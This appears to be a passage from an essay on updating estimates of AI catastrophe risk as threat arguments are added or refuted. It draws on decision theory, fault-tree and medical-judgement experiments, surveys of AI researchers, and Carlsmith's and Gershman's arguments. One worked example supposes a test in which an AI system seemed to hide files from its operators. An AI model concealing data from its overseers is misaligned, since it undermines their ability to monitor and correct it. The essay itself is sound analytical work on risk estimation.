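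In one case, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think there is a 50% chance it is the landlord and a 50% chance it is Bob, the only tenant you know of. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. In the other case, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin, and you believe the tails side always shows a lion. Then you learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead.

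| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | 50% | 40% |
| Bob | 50% | 40% |
| Other tenant | – | 20% |
| Heads | 50% | 50% |
| Tails with a lion | 50% | 40% |
| Tails with Stonehenge | – | 10% |

The exact figures after the change are illustrative, but the pattern is hard to dispute. The landlord and Bob should stay equally likely to be the singer, so the chance that the singer is a tenant rises from 50% to 60%. The chance that the coin lands tails should stay at 50%, so the probability assigned to Stonehenge should come entirely from the lion's.

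Strict reverse Bayesianism gets both cases wrong. Before you thought of the other tenant, "a tenant is singing" and "Bob is singing" each had the same credence as "the landlord is singing". If both ratios must stay at 1 to 1, the first two claims must each stay at 50%, which leaves the other tenant with a probability of zero. The same reasoning gives Stonehenge a probability of zero. A looser rule would have to specify which ratio to keep, and the numbers alone don't distinguish the flat case from the coin case.

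Whether a newly conceived mechanism, D, should raise a forecaster's original 20% estimate depends on where that estimate came from. If it came from a judgement about the outcome as a whole, such as how often feared technologies have caused disasters, the 20% already includes D. If the forecaster added up the named mechanisms and left no room for others, D should raise the total.

Mahtani traces the difference to attitudes people already have towards possibilities they are not consciously considering. A first-time visitor to a shared house would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, but a close friend who has often stayed in a small flat would be astonished to meet one there. The visitor must therefore have been somewhat disposed to expect other tenants, even if the thought had never occurred to them. The forecaster can similarly ask how surprising it would have been, a week ago,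 to hear that a catastrophe had happened through D.

### When the old ratios should change

A new possibility can also change how likely the old ones are relative to each other. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, you see your partner enter your best friend's house after saying she had to work late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they are planning a surprise party for you. An affair becomes less likely relative to a warm friendship, although you have seen nothing new.

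The same thing can happen with a threat argument. Suppose the forecaster's 8% for A partly reflects a test in which an AI system seemed to hide files from its operators. The forecaster thought this result four times as probable if A will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. A colleague then points out that a fault in the testing software could have made the files disappear. If the result now seems only twice as probable, the odds of A fall by half, from 8 to 92 to 4 to 92. The catastrophe estimate falls to 16/96, or 16.7%, because someone thought of a new possibility.

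Refinement can also have this effect. In another of their examples, you are wondering whether the foreign film at your local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and you realise that its language might be easy or difficult. You think the owner would choose a film in easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers, so you now consider a thriller more likely. A defender of reverse Bayesianism could split such cases into two steps, in which you first add the possibility and keep the old ratios, then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson object that nothing in the second step could count as learning.

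*Beyond Uncertainty* gives two conditions under which the ratio between a person's credences in two old hypotheses stays the same. First, the new possibility must not favour either hypothesis, which holds if it excludes both or leaves their ratio unchanged when it is true. Second, the person's credences in both hypotheses, on the assumption that things are as they previously supposed, must not change. Steele and Stefánsson added the second condition after Mahtani's coin example showed that the first was not enough. If the coin lands on Stonehenge, it lands on neither heads nor a lion, yet only the lion should lose credence when Stonehenge is added as a possibility. The two conditions together logically imply that the ratio stays the same, so the principle adds no constraint of its own on what to believe. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that any general rule for awareness growth exists.

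Aronowitz complains that an account with so much freedom is hard to prove wrong. It would also let a forecaster justify almost any new estimate. To get around this, Romanovskiy accepts that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but still uses it as part of a general procedure. In practice, a forecaster can keep the old ratios by default and write down a reason for each departure, such as the possible software fault.

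### How inconsistent bookkeeping inflates an estimate

Mistakes matter most when a forecaster repeats them. Imagine one who gives each new threat 5 fresh points. When critics refute the threat, the forecaster reasons that something like it may still be out there, and moves its 5 points to the catch-all. Both steps seem sensible on their own, since one takes new ideas seriously and the other looks like humility about the unknown. But points enter the catastrophe side of the table and never leave. After n threats have come and gone, the estimate is:

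(20 + 5n) ÷ (100 + 5n)

The risk estimate reaches 23.8% after one cycle, 36% (45/125) after five and 50% after twelve, and it approaches 100% if the process continues. After five cycles, the catch-all alone holds 29 of the 125 points, or 23.2%. Yet critics have refuted every new threat, and the forecaster has no new evidence of danger.

The next table compares the four possible combinations after five cycles. In the top row, each new threat takes a quarter of whatever is in the catch-all.

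| How each new threat enters | Deleted when refuted | Returned to the catch-all when refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the catch-all | 17.5% | 20% |
| Given 5 fresh points | 20% | 36% |

If a threat's weight is taken from the catch-all and deleted when the threat is refuted, the estimate falls. If the weight is newly added and later deleted, the estimate rises until the threat is refuted, then returns to its earlier level. If the weight is taken from the catch-all and put back, the estimate stays at 20% however many threats are refuted. Only the combination in the bottom right corner, where weight is newly added and later moved to the catch-all, leaves the total inflated.

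Failed arguments can be a reason to enlarge the catch-all if they show that researchers are looking in the wrong places. But in the previous section's model, three failures raised the unlisted risk by only 0.6 percentage points. The inflating forecaster raises it by 3 to 5 percentage points with every failure, without claiming that researchers are looking in the wrong places.

Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle, Awareness Reflection, that rules this habit out. If you expect nothing to change between now and some later date except that you become aware of more, your credence now should equal the credence you expect to have then. A forecaster who can foresee five more cycles should therefore either report 36% today or, if that seems absurd, change the method.

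A simple version of their betting argument for the principle works here. At 20%, the forecaster thinks $80 is a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if there is no catastrophe. A bookmaker who knows the routine sells the forecaster one, waits for five threats to come and go, and buys it back for $64. The forecaster has lost $16 whether or not a catastrophe happens. The principle does not apply if the forecaster expects something, such as a mind-altering drug, to distort their judgement in the meantime.

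### The same error with safeguards

Optimists can make the same mistake in reverse. If a forecaster adds 5 points to the no-catastrophe row for each newly conceived safeguard, and keeps them there after engineers show that the safeguard would not work, the estimate falls from 20% to 16% (20/125) after five cycles. The change is smaller than in the other direction because 25 points make less difference to a row that already has 80. A forecaster who began at 80% would drop to 64%.

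The two mistakes do not cancel out. After five failed threats and five failed safeguards, catastrophe has 45 of the 150 points, or 30%, and more cycles move the estimate towards 50% wherever it started.

The same remedy works for safeguards as for threats. Suppose that 4 of the 80 points for no catastrophe belong to futures in which a safeguard nobody has thought of yet prevents one. The forecaster can assign 1 of those 4 points to a newly conceived safeguard, which leaves the estimated risk of catastrophe at 20%. If engineers then show that the safeguard cannot work, deleting its point raises the estimate to 20/99, or 20.2%. Describing a safeguard may also lead someone to build it. Because that would change the world, the forecaster should assess its effect separately.

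### When a new mechanism should raise the total

A newly conceived threat can still raise the total above 20%, because it may be more probable than the catch-all allowed for. Suppose researchers have already demonstrated most of the steps that D requires, and the forecaster assigns 5% to D and another 2% to mechanisms still unknown. These 7 points exceed the catch-all's 4, so the other rows have to shrink from 96 points to 93, and the new estimate is 22.5%. The forecaster has raised the catch-all deliberately, for a stated reason, and can reverse the change if the demonstrations turn out to be flawed.

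If D was easy to find, that may also show that the catch-all was too small. Suppose the forecaster sees a one in three chance that AI offers many unlisted routes to catastrophe, which would put the unlisted risk at 10%, and a two in three chance that it offers few, which would put it at 1%. The average is the same 4% as before. A small team then spends a month looking for a plausible new mechanism. It has a 60% chance of finding one if there are many unlisted routes and a 20% chance if there are few.

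| Result of the search | Chance that there are many routes | Risk from D and other unlisted mechanisms | Catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | 33.3% | 4.0% | 20.0% |
| The team finds D | 60% | 6.4% | 22.0% |
| The team finds nothing | 20% | 2.8% | 19.0% |

The team has a one in three chance of success, so the weighted average of the two possible estimates is 20%, as Awareness Reflection requires. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a success must also lower it after a failure, though by less, because failure was more likely.

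Discovering D can also change the forecaster's estimate of the remaining unknowns. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, point out that a discovery can make people's sense of their own ignorance shrink, grow or stay the same. Mapping more of the Earth left fewer regions to find, but discovering the structure of DNA opened up questions that nobody had known to ask. If D fills the last obvious gap in a well-organised list, the forecaster can reduce what is left in the catch-all. If D is the first known threat to arise from many AI systems interacting, similar threats may remain undiscovered, and the catch-all may need to grow even after D has its own row.

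The team's success is evidence only because it was three times as likely if there were many routes to disaster as if there were few. But plausible disaster stories may be so easy to invent that a month's work would produce one in either case. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the estimate should stay at 20% however many stories the team produces, unless one of them proves more probable than the catch-all allowed for.

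## How people revise estimates when possibilities are removed

Psychologists have studied how people respond when a possibility is removed from a list, mostly with questions about broken-down cars, hospital patients and lost hunters. Their subjects made several errors that forecasters of AI catastrophes could also make. Some would leave an estimate too high after a threat argument is refuted, and others too low.

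### Causes left off the list

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes an experiment in which students saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start. One group of 93 saw six branches and a seventh labelled "all other problems", and estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each would cause. Another group of 29 saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The instructions warned both groups that the named categories probably did not cover everything. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives these instructions and figures.

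The second group should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems". The table compares their answers with two calculations based on the full-tree group's figures. One moves the missing causes to "all other problems", and the other deletes them and rescales the rest.

| Cause | Full tree | Shortened tree | Missing causes moved to "other" | Missing causes deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
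| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39.0% | – | – | – |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |

The students' answers are within about a point of the last column, so they treated causes missing from the page almost as if someone had ruled them out. A third group of 26, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, did slightly better. They gave "all other problems" 22.7%. The right figure was 61.1%, and treating the missing causes as ruled out would have given 16.7%.

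Deleting a row is correct when a threat argument has been refuted, but not when it has dropped out of discussion without being refuted. In the earlier example, proponents had stopped making an argument, which lowered the estimate for mechanism A from 8% to about 6% and put the catastrophe estimate at 18.4%. A forecaster who reacts as the students did to a current list of threats that no longer includes A will arrive at 13.0% instead.

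Omitting branches can also directly lower people's estimate of the total. Slovic and colleagues report that, in a second study, people who saw a shortened tree thought starting failures of all kinds were less likely than did people who saw the full tree. By contrast, the students in *Fault trees* thought a cause was more important when its branch was split in two.

The researchers repeated the test on car mechanics with about 15 years' experience. Sixteen of them saw the tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief, and gave "all other problems" 21.5%. Judging by 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, the figure should have been 44.1%. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing probability to "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved only 16%. That is a larger difference than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive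 as lay people. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they too failed to adjust completely.

One explanation is that missing causes do not come to mind. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this against two alternatives, that people are unsure which category a cause belongs to and that their answers depend on how credible they find the task's cover story. They concluded that failing to think of missing causes is a broad threat to judgements of likelihood, and that uncertainty about categories adds to it. Both problems should be worse for AI, where nobody has yet thought of many of the missing causes.

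### Why longer lists raise the total

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation, which is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description brings to mind a certain amount of support, written s, and the judged probability of a hypothesis H is:

s(H) ÷ (s(H) + s(not H))

Replacing a general description with a list of specific cases, which the theory calls unpacking, usually increases its support. Suppose the evidence about AI stays the same, and the words "AI catastrophe" bring to mind 1 unit of support and "no catastrophe" 4, so the judged probability is 20%. If an interviewer asks instead about "a catastrophe through A, B, C or something else", the support might rise to 1.5 and the probability to 27.3%. If the interviewer lists only ways that things could go well, and raises the support for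 "no catastrophe" to 6, the probability falls to 14.3%. Listing both kinds of case brings it back to 20%.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory by describing a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50% on average. The other half saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, which covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The longer list also lowered the average estimate for gastroenteritis from 31% to 16%.

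In another test, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one outcome. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These outcomes cover every case, so the averages should sum to 100%, but they sum to 164%. When the researchers asked medical students about only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or not, the averages were 78% and 21%, which sum to 99%. The inflation comes from comparing one specific outcome with a vague set of alternatives. A survey that asks separately about many specific AI threats and adds up the answers could inflate the total in the same way.

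Planners of searches for lost hikers and hunters divide a map into segments, assign each a probability, and reserve some probability for a catch-all, "the rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, says the most common reason a search takes too long is that the lost person has left the area and the planners are slow to extend it. A low starting probability for the rest of the world contributes to the delay. If it starts at 5%, two failed searches of the whole area, each with a 50% chance of finding someone who is there, raise it only to 17.4%, whereas the same searches would raise a starting probability of 20% to 50%.

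Hill gave 32 men trained in search planning a fictional case about a deer hunter missing in a Canadian forest. They all first estimated the chances that the hunter was inside and outside the search area. Half then rated five segments inside the area, and the other half rated five routes by which the hunter could have left. Finally, everyone repeated the first two estimates.

| Group | Outside the area, at first | Outside the area, afterwards |
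|---|---|---|
| Rated five segments inside | 16% | 14% |
| Rated five ways out | 19% | 22% |

The difference between the groups is statistically significant but small, and only 11 of the 32 planners raised their estimate for the side they had examined. Experience did not make this less common. Eight of the 16 more experienced planners raised their estimate, compared with three of the other 16, though a gap of that size could be chance.

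The sums of the separate ratings were much further off. Planners who had given the hunter a 19% chance of being outside the area then rated five ways he could have left it, and those ratings added up to 72%. A few minutes later, the same planners put the chance that he was outside at 22%. The ratings from those who rated the five segments added up to 107%, although the total cannot exceed 100%.

A forecaster can therefore get very different totals by judging each mechanism separately and by judging the overall risk of catastrophe, and mixing the two methods overstates how much a refutation lowers the risk. Suppose the forecaster puts the overall risk at 20% but, judging each row on its own, gives A 16%, B 10%, C 6% and the catch-all 8%, for a total of 40%. Subtracting A's 16% from 20% would leave only 4%. If the forecaster trusts the overall figure, they should first halve each row, which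 restores the original table. Removing A then gives an overall risk of 13.0%.

Hill suggests that search planners consider how the missing person might have left the search area before they rate the segments inside it, or that half the team do this while the other half work in the usual order. He warns that considering this first could make planners abandon the right area too soon. The equivalent for AI risk would be to list reasons for safety as carefully as reasons for danger.

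Some experiments have found that people judge a category less likely when they see unusual examples of it than when they see only its name. A list of far-fetched AI disasters could therefore lower a reader's estimate. But refuting a threat requires describing it, and Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it easier to imagine and so seem more probable, regardless of the evidence. They cite the biologists who drew attention to the remote risks of recombinant DNA research in the 1970s and quickly regretted it, because the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity.

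### Eliminating possibilities one at a time

The desk problem tests real elimination because each drawer searched turns out to be empty, whereas subjects in the fault-tree studies were never told that a cause had been ruled out. Falk and colleagues gave 61 undergraduates and high-school students two problems each, one about the letter in the desk and one about a late-night bus. The bus has a 60% chance of still running and, if so, is equally likely to arrive in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. As the search or wait went on, each student judged the overall chance of success in one problem and the chance of success at the next step in the other.

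Of the 61 students, 35 saw that the overall chance falls, but only 12 also saw that the chance at the next step rises. No student who had to give numbers got a full set of three right. Two mistaken shortcuts account for 81 of the 122 answer sheets. On 43 sheets, the student kept the overall chance fixed, like a forecaster who stays at 20% after A is ruled out. On the other 38, the student kept the chance per drawer or interval fixed, like a forecaster who subtracts A's 8 points and stops at 12%.

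Thirteen students used one shortcut for the first problem and the other for the second. The same person can therefore underreact to one refutation and overreact to the next, without a lasting bias towards alarm or reassurance.

Many of the students thought of the probability as a property of the desk. One wrote that it was 80%, "and that's it!" Others compared the search to a lottery or a run of births. All of them had taken some introductory statistics, and Falk and colleagues suspect that they had learned too well that earlier coin flips don't affect later ones, and wrongly applied the lesson to drawers.

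The version with two locked drawers helped considerably. Eighteen of 54 new students solved it, and in a later group of 109, 44% got the overall chance right and 67% got the chance for the next drawer right. All 163 then tried the bus problem, and none answered every part correctly. People who know how to rescale in one setting evidently don't do it in another without prompting, so forecasters have good reason to write the rows down each time.

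Karl Halvor Teigen and Gideon Keren later simplified the bus problem. In their version, a bus leaves early on 10% of days and more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. This rules out the 80% of days when the bus leaves zero to ten minutes late. The two remaining cases are equally likely, so he has a 50% chance of catching the bus. Most people answered 10% or 90%. They kept the original figures for the remaining possibilities instead of rescaling them.

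Falk and colleagues note that people hope for a letter or a bus. They expected that answers might differ if each step could instead reveal a bullet or the return of a cancer, but they did not test this.

### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Other psychologists have created a belief in the laboratory and then removed its only support. In 1975, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked students to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. They told some students they had got 24 out of 25 right and others only 10. The researchers then revealed that they had made up the scores before the students began. Students given the high score still rated their own ability higher than students given the low score did.

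This revelation is a pure undercutting defeater, so each student's opinion should have returned to where it started. The forecaster would make the same kind of error by leaving A at 4% or 5% after a refutation that should return it to 2%.

Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross looked for the cause in an experiment published in 1980. Some participants read about a successful firefighter who liked taking risks and an unsuccessful one who was cautious, and others read the reverse. The researchers then admitted that they had invented both men. Participants still believed in the relationship between risk-taking and success that the cases had suggested, especially if they had written an explanation of it. The explanation did not depend on the two invented cases, so participants could still believe it after the cases were withdrawn.

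A participant who has thought of a good reason why cautious people make better firefighters has some support for the claim, even if a false story prompted the thought. But the researchers assigned the stories at random, and the two groups ended up with opposite beliefs, so the stories were still influencing them. People who have spent years explaining how a threat would work are in a similar position. Some of their explanations may be sound, but they would probably have looked harder for reasons to expect safety if the first argument had supported that conclusion.

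Ross and colleagues largely removed the effect by telling participants about it and how it might apply to them. Cathy McFarland and colleagues reported in 2007 that it also disappeared when researchers told participants that the test itself was bogus, not just their scores. Anderson found that it weakened when people had to explain why the opposite relationship might hold. A partial refutation therefore seems more likely than a thorough one to leave a false belief in place.

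People also find it easier to give up a retracted explanation when they have a replacement. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert (1994) had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Readers still used the paint and gas to explain details of the fire, but did so less if the correction supplied another cause, such as arson. A replacement is useful when an event has certainly happened and needs a cause. An AI catastrophe has not happened, so a forecaster who finds it easier to give up mechanism A once mechanism D is available may be keeping the old total risk estimate for no good reason.

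### Good news and bad news

A refuted threat is good news, and some psychologists believe that people accept good news more readily than bad. Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan (2011) asked 19 volunteers to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw the average rate for people like them, and later they estimated again. When the average was lower than their first estimate, they moved further towards it than when it was higher.

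David Eil and Justin Rao (2011) ranked students in groups of ten by intelligence or by how attractive others found them. The students estimated their probability of holding each rank, then learned three times whether they ranked above or below a randomly chosen member of the group. Their revisions came close to Bayes' rule after good news, but they gave bad news too little weight and responded to it less predictably.

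If forecasters behaved this way about AI, they would quickly drop refuted threats and be slow to accept new ones. Sceptics usually accuse people who worry about AI of the opposite, saying that they readily accept new dangers and dismiss refutations. The experiments do not show whether that accusation is fair, but they offer little support for it as a claim about people in general.

The finding is in dispute. Punit Shah and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the experiment on James's reference, argued in 2016 that Sharot's method can produce the pattern by itself. Suppose a woman thinks the average risk of some disease is 40% and her own risk is half that, or 20%. She learns that the average is really 30%. This is good news, and she sensibly lowers her estimate to 15%, half the new average. But the method compares the 30% with her 20%, counts the news as bad, and records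 a move in the wrong direction. Most people think they are at less risk than average, so this error mainly affects the supposedly bad news and makes people look unresponsive to it. Shah and colleagues simulated perfectly rational people and found the same apparent bias.

Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry remains when researchers also ask people what they think the average is. In 2022, Jason Burton and three of the critics found a similar asymmetry for events that are neither good nor bad, which optimism cannot explain. Eil and Rao's design avoids misclassifying news because it compares each student's answers with Bayes' rule. But in a related economic experiment, Alexander Coutts (2019) found that people responded to good, bad and neutral news in much the same way.

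The asymmetry may also depend on mood. In experiments published by Garrett, Sharot and others in 2018, it disappeared in volunteers who expected to give a stressful speech, and in firefighters when they felt anxious on duty, because both groups took more notice of bad news. People who feel threatened by AI might respond similarly, but it is unclear which news they would welcome. These experiments mostly concern a person's own health, intelligence or looks, whereas someone who has publicly warned about mechanism A for years may be embarrassed to learn that it is harmless. Even if people do respond unequally to good and bad news about AI, that alone would not show that they are being irrational.

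### Estimates of AI risk

A late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows a pattern like the one in the fault-tree and medical studies. Respondents gave a median answer of 5% when asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was 10% when they were asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control advanced AI systems, although that is only one way it could happen. Different people answered the two questions, so chance may account for part of the gap. Support theory also predicts a gap in this direction, because the second question names a mechanism.

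If the wording alone can double the median, a survey that drops a question about a retired mechanism may record a lower risk even if nobody has changed their mind. To measure a real change, researchers have to ask the same people the same questions more than once.

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics debate the subject for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's change was 250 times as large in percentage points. But as likelihood ratios the changes were 3/4 and 6/5, so both groups treated eight weeks of argument as weak evidence.

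In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, with the premises behind each, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, guests disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and much less about values or present facts. Refutations and new evidence could in principle reduce disagreements about causes and forecasts.

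Only 6.1% of the conclusions in the collection rested on more than one line of argument. The guests probably had more support for their conclusions than this figure indicates, because people in an interview rarely give every reason they have, and a guest may reach a similar conclusion more than once using different arguments. A single refutation is therefore less likely to remove all the support for a conclusion than the figure alone would suggest. The researchers also had to infer about a third of the causal premises, which were implicit, so a critic may refute what a guest said without addressing an unstated assumption the guest relied on.

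None of these studies measured how people change a catastrophe estimate when a specific threat argument fails. Researchers could test this by asking forecasters to fill in a table like the one for mechanisms A, B and C, showing them a refutation of A that they accept, and asking them to fill in the whole table again. The new total would suggest whether the forecasters had subtracted, rescaled or kept the old figure. Researchers would also need to ask them for their reasons, because keeping the old figure is not always a mistake.

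## When unequal updating is justified and when it is a bias

A forecaster with consistent beliefs can raise a catastrophe estimate by 45 points after one piece of bad news and lower it by only 5 after a piece of good news. Probability theory allows the steps to differ in size, provided that they balance on average. Experiments therefore cannot establish whether people are biased just by comparing the sizes of their revisions after good and bad news.

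### Steps that balance

This requirement, known as conservation of expected evidence, is the rule behind the earlier argument about Richard and the octopus: today's credence must equal the weighted average of the possible later ones. The proof takes two lines. If H is the hypothesis and E is the evidence, the average future credence is:

P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

= P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H)

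The second line follows because E either occurs or does not, so the two cases cover every way H could be true.

A forecaster who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% is waiting for the result of a safety test. The forecaster expects a pass with 90% probability, which would lower the estimate to 5%, and a failure with 10% probability, which would raise it to 55%. The plan is coherent because the average, 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55%, equals the current 10%. These figures are right if the test produces a failure in 55% of the cases where a catastrophe is coming and in 5% of the cases where none is. A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 11, and a pass has a ratio of 9/19, or about one half. The upward step is nine times as large because a failure is much stronger evidence. Critics of asymmetric updating object to unequal responses to evidence of equal strength.

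If the same forecaster would lower the estimate only to 8% after a pass, the average becomes 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 55%, or 12.7%. That is above the current 10%, so the forecaster can expect, before seeing any result, to become more worried. A forecaster who would drop to 5% after a pass but rise only to 30% after a failure has an average of 7.5%, and can expect to become less worried. An observer who sees only a revision from 10% to 8% cannot tell whether it is biased without knowing what the forecaster would have done after a failure.

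### How much more worried one can expect to become

In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that his worry about AI had grown as the technology improved, and asked whether this could happen to a consistent reasoner. He first explained that consistent reasoners can sometimes predict the direction of their next update, though the rule for updating is often misread as forbidding this. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming more confident. The small chance of falling from 99% to zero balances the large chance of rising by one point. In general, people should expect new evidence to move them towards what they already believe, so a forecaster who thinks a catastrophe unlikely should usually expect to grow less worried.

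Carlsmith also notes that a credence should never have more than a 50% chance of later doubling, or more than a 10% chance of growing tenfold. More generally, the chance that it will grow by a factor of x is at most 1/x. To see why, suppose a credence of p has a chance q of reaching x times p. Even if it falls to zero in every other case, the average is q × x × p. This cannot exceed p, so q cannot exceed 1/x. The limit also covers temporary peaks, because the same reasoning applies at the first moment the credence gets that high.

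These limits are strict for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith's example is another philosopher, David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate can have at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever raising it to 0.2% in response to evidence. Similarly, someone who is 99.99% sure of a catastrophe should see less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%. But a low estimate can be very likely to fall. A forecaster at 10% could consistently see an almost 95% chance that their estimate will halve, if the only other possibility is a jump to 100%.

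An estimate that keeps swinging back and forth is suspect too. A move from 20% to 30% has a probability of at most 2/3, and a move back to 20% has a probability of at most 7/8, because the chance of safety rises from 70% to 80%. So the chance of ten such round trips in a row is less than half a percent. Carlsmith admits that his own worry changes from day to day. One explanation, which he credits to Katja Grace, is that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at a time.

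Carlsmith treats steadily rising worry as a warning sign in someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely, especially if AI is progressing about as fast as they expected. Suppose a person puts the risk at 20% if the next model turns out to be frighteningly capable, but will feel that it is 50% when they see such a model. They would agree today to sell a ticket for $30 if such a model appears, with the ticket paying $100 if there is a catastrophe. Once they saw the model, they would consider the ticket worth $50. Carlsmith thinks he made a mistake of this kind. In a report on AI risk, he put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant advanced systems would exist by then at 65%, which implied a risk of only about 8% if they did exist. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he saw such systems, and soon more than doubled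 his estimate.

Some people should expect to become more worried before they become less so. In an example that Carlsmith takes from Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, you will see a "no waterfall" sign after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. You should be 80% confident that you will see no sign and raise your estimate to 10%, even though you will probably survive. A forecaster who thinks advanced AI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, is in a similar position. Their total risk estimate could rise even in a year when critics refute mechanism A, because the arrival of more capable systems makes the other mechanisms more likely to operate. But in the boat example, the lack of a sign only justifies a rise from 8% to 10%, and someone who jumps to 50%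 needs another reason.

Carlsmith warns against using these limits to defend an old figure. Someone who said 0.1% last year and now finds 10% more reasonable should admit the earlier mistake rather than lower the new figure to look consistent.

### The refuted argument carried little weight

A forecaster who barely lowers an estimate after a refutation may say that the argument never mattered much, and this can be true. If A had accounted for 1 of the original 20 points instead of 8, a proof that A is impossible would lower the estimate only to 19/99, or 19.2%.

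The trouble is that people can decide how much an argument mattered after they learn that it has failed, though their earlier estimates may contradict them. Suppose someone's estimate was 10% before they heard the argument and 20% afterwards. The argument multiplied their odds by 2.25, so if critics undercut it, the estimate should return to 10% unless other support has since arrived. Small deductions also add up. A forecaster who starts at 20% and dismisses each refuted argument as worth only 1 percentage point should be at 15.8% after five refutations and 11.1% after ten. If they are still at 20% after ten, they have not deducted even the small weights they claimed.

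### The central belief has independent support

A belief can also survive a failed prediction when the fault lies in another assumption used to make the prediction. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, gives the example of Uranus, whose orbit did not match what Newton's theory of gravity seemed to predict. In 1845, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory and gave up the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. Observers found the unknown planet, Neptune, a year later.

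Let h be the central hypothesis, here Newton's theory, and a the auxiliary assumption, here that there are no other planets. The observation d rules out h and a being true together, but fits every other combination. Gershman gives a formula, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens, for the new credence in h:

P(h | d) = P(h) × (1 − P(a | h)) ÷ (1 − P(a | h) × P(h))

The table applies it to several starting points, assuming that h and a were independent beforehand.

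| Central belief before | Auxiliary before | Central belief after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 81.8% | 9.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 47.4% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 20% | 50% | 11.1% | 44.4% |

In the first row, the observation counts almost entirely against the auxiliary assumption. Someone who is 90% sure that advanced AI will be catastrophic, but only half sure that present systems would already show it, can still be 82% sure after seeing present systems behave well, without any motivated reasoning. For a forecaster who starts at 20%, the same observation nearly halves the estimate. The defence therefore works best for people who were already confident, and they have to explain the basis for that confidence.

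Gershman says he is explaining why people's beliefs resist evidence, not proving that they should. The formula also generously assumes that the central belief predicts the observation with certainty once the auxiliary is dropped. If the belief gives the observation only a 50% chance, the 90% in the first row falls to 69%.

No one can use this defence indefinitely, either. Under the formula's assumptions, each failed prediction multiplies the odds of the central belief by 1 − P(a | h). If every auxiliary had a 50% chance of being true, five failures would reduce a credence of 90% to 22% (odds of 9 to 1 would become 9 to 32). Le Verrier later tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, Vulcan. He died convinced that it existed, but Einstein's theory of gravity explained the anomaly without it.

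### Surprises make hard engineering harder

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a well-known pessimist about AI, has made an argument that could justify leaving a risk estimate unchanged when a specific threat argument is retired. He accepts that he must be wrong about something, but compares AI to a first attempt at building a rocket. If the builders have misunderstood something, it would be surprising if their mistake made the rocket fly twice as high on half the fuel. By this reasoning, evidence that people have misunderstood AI is not reassuring.

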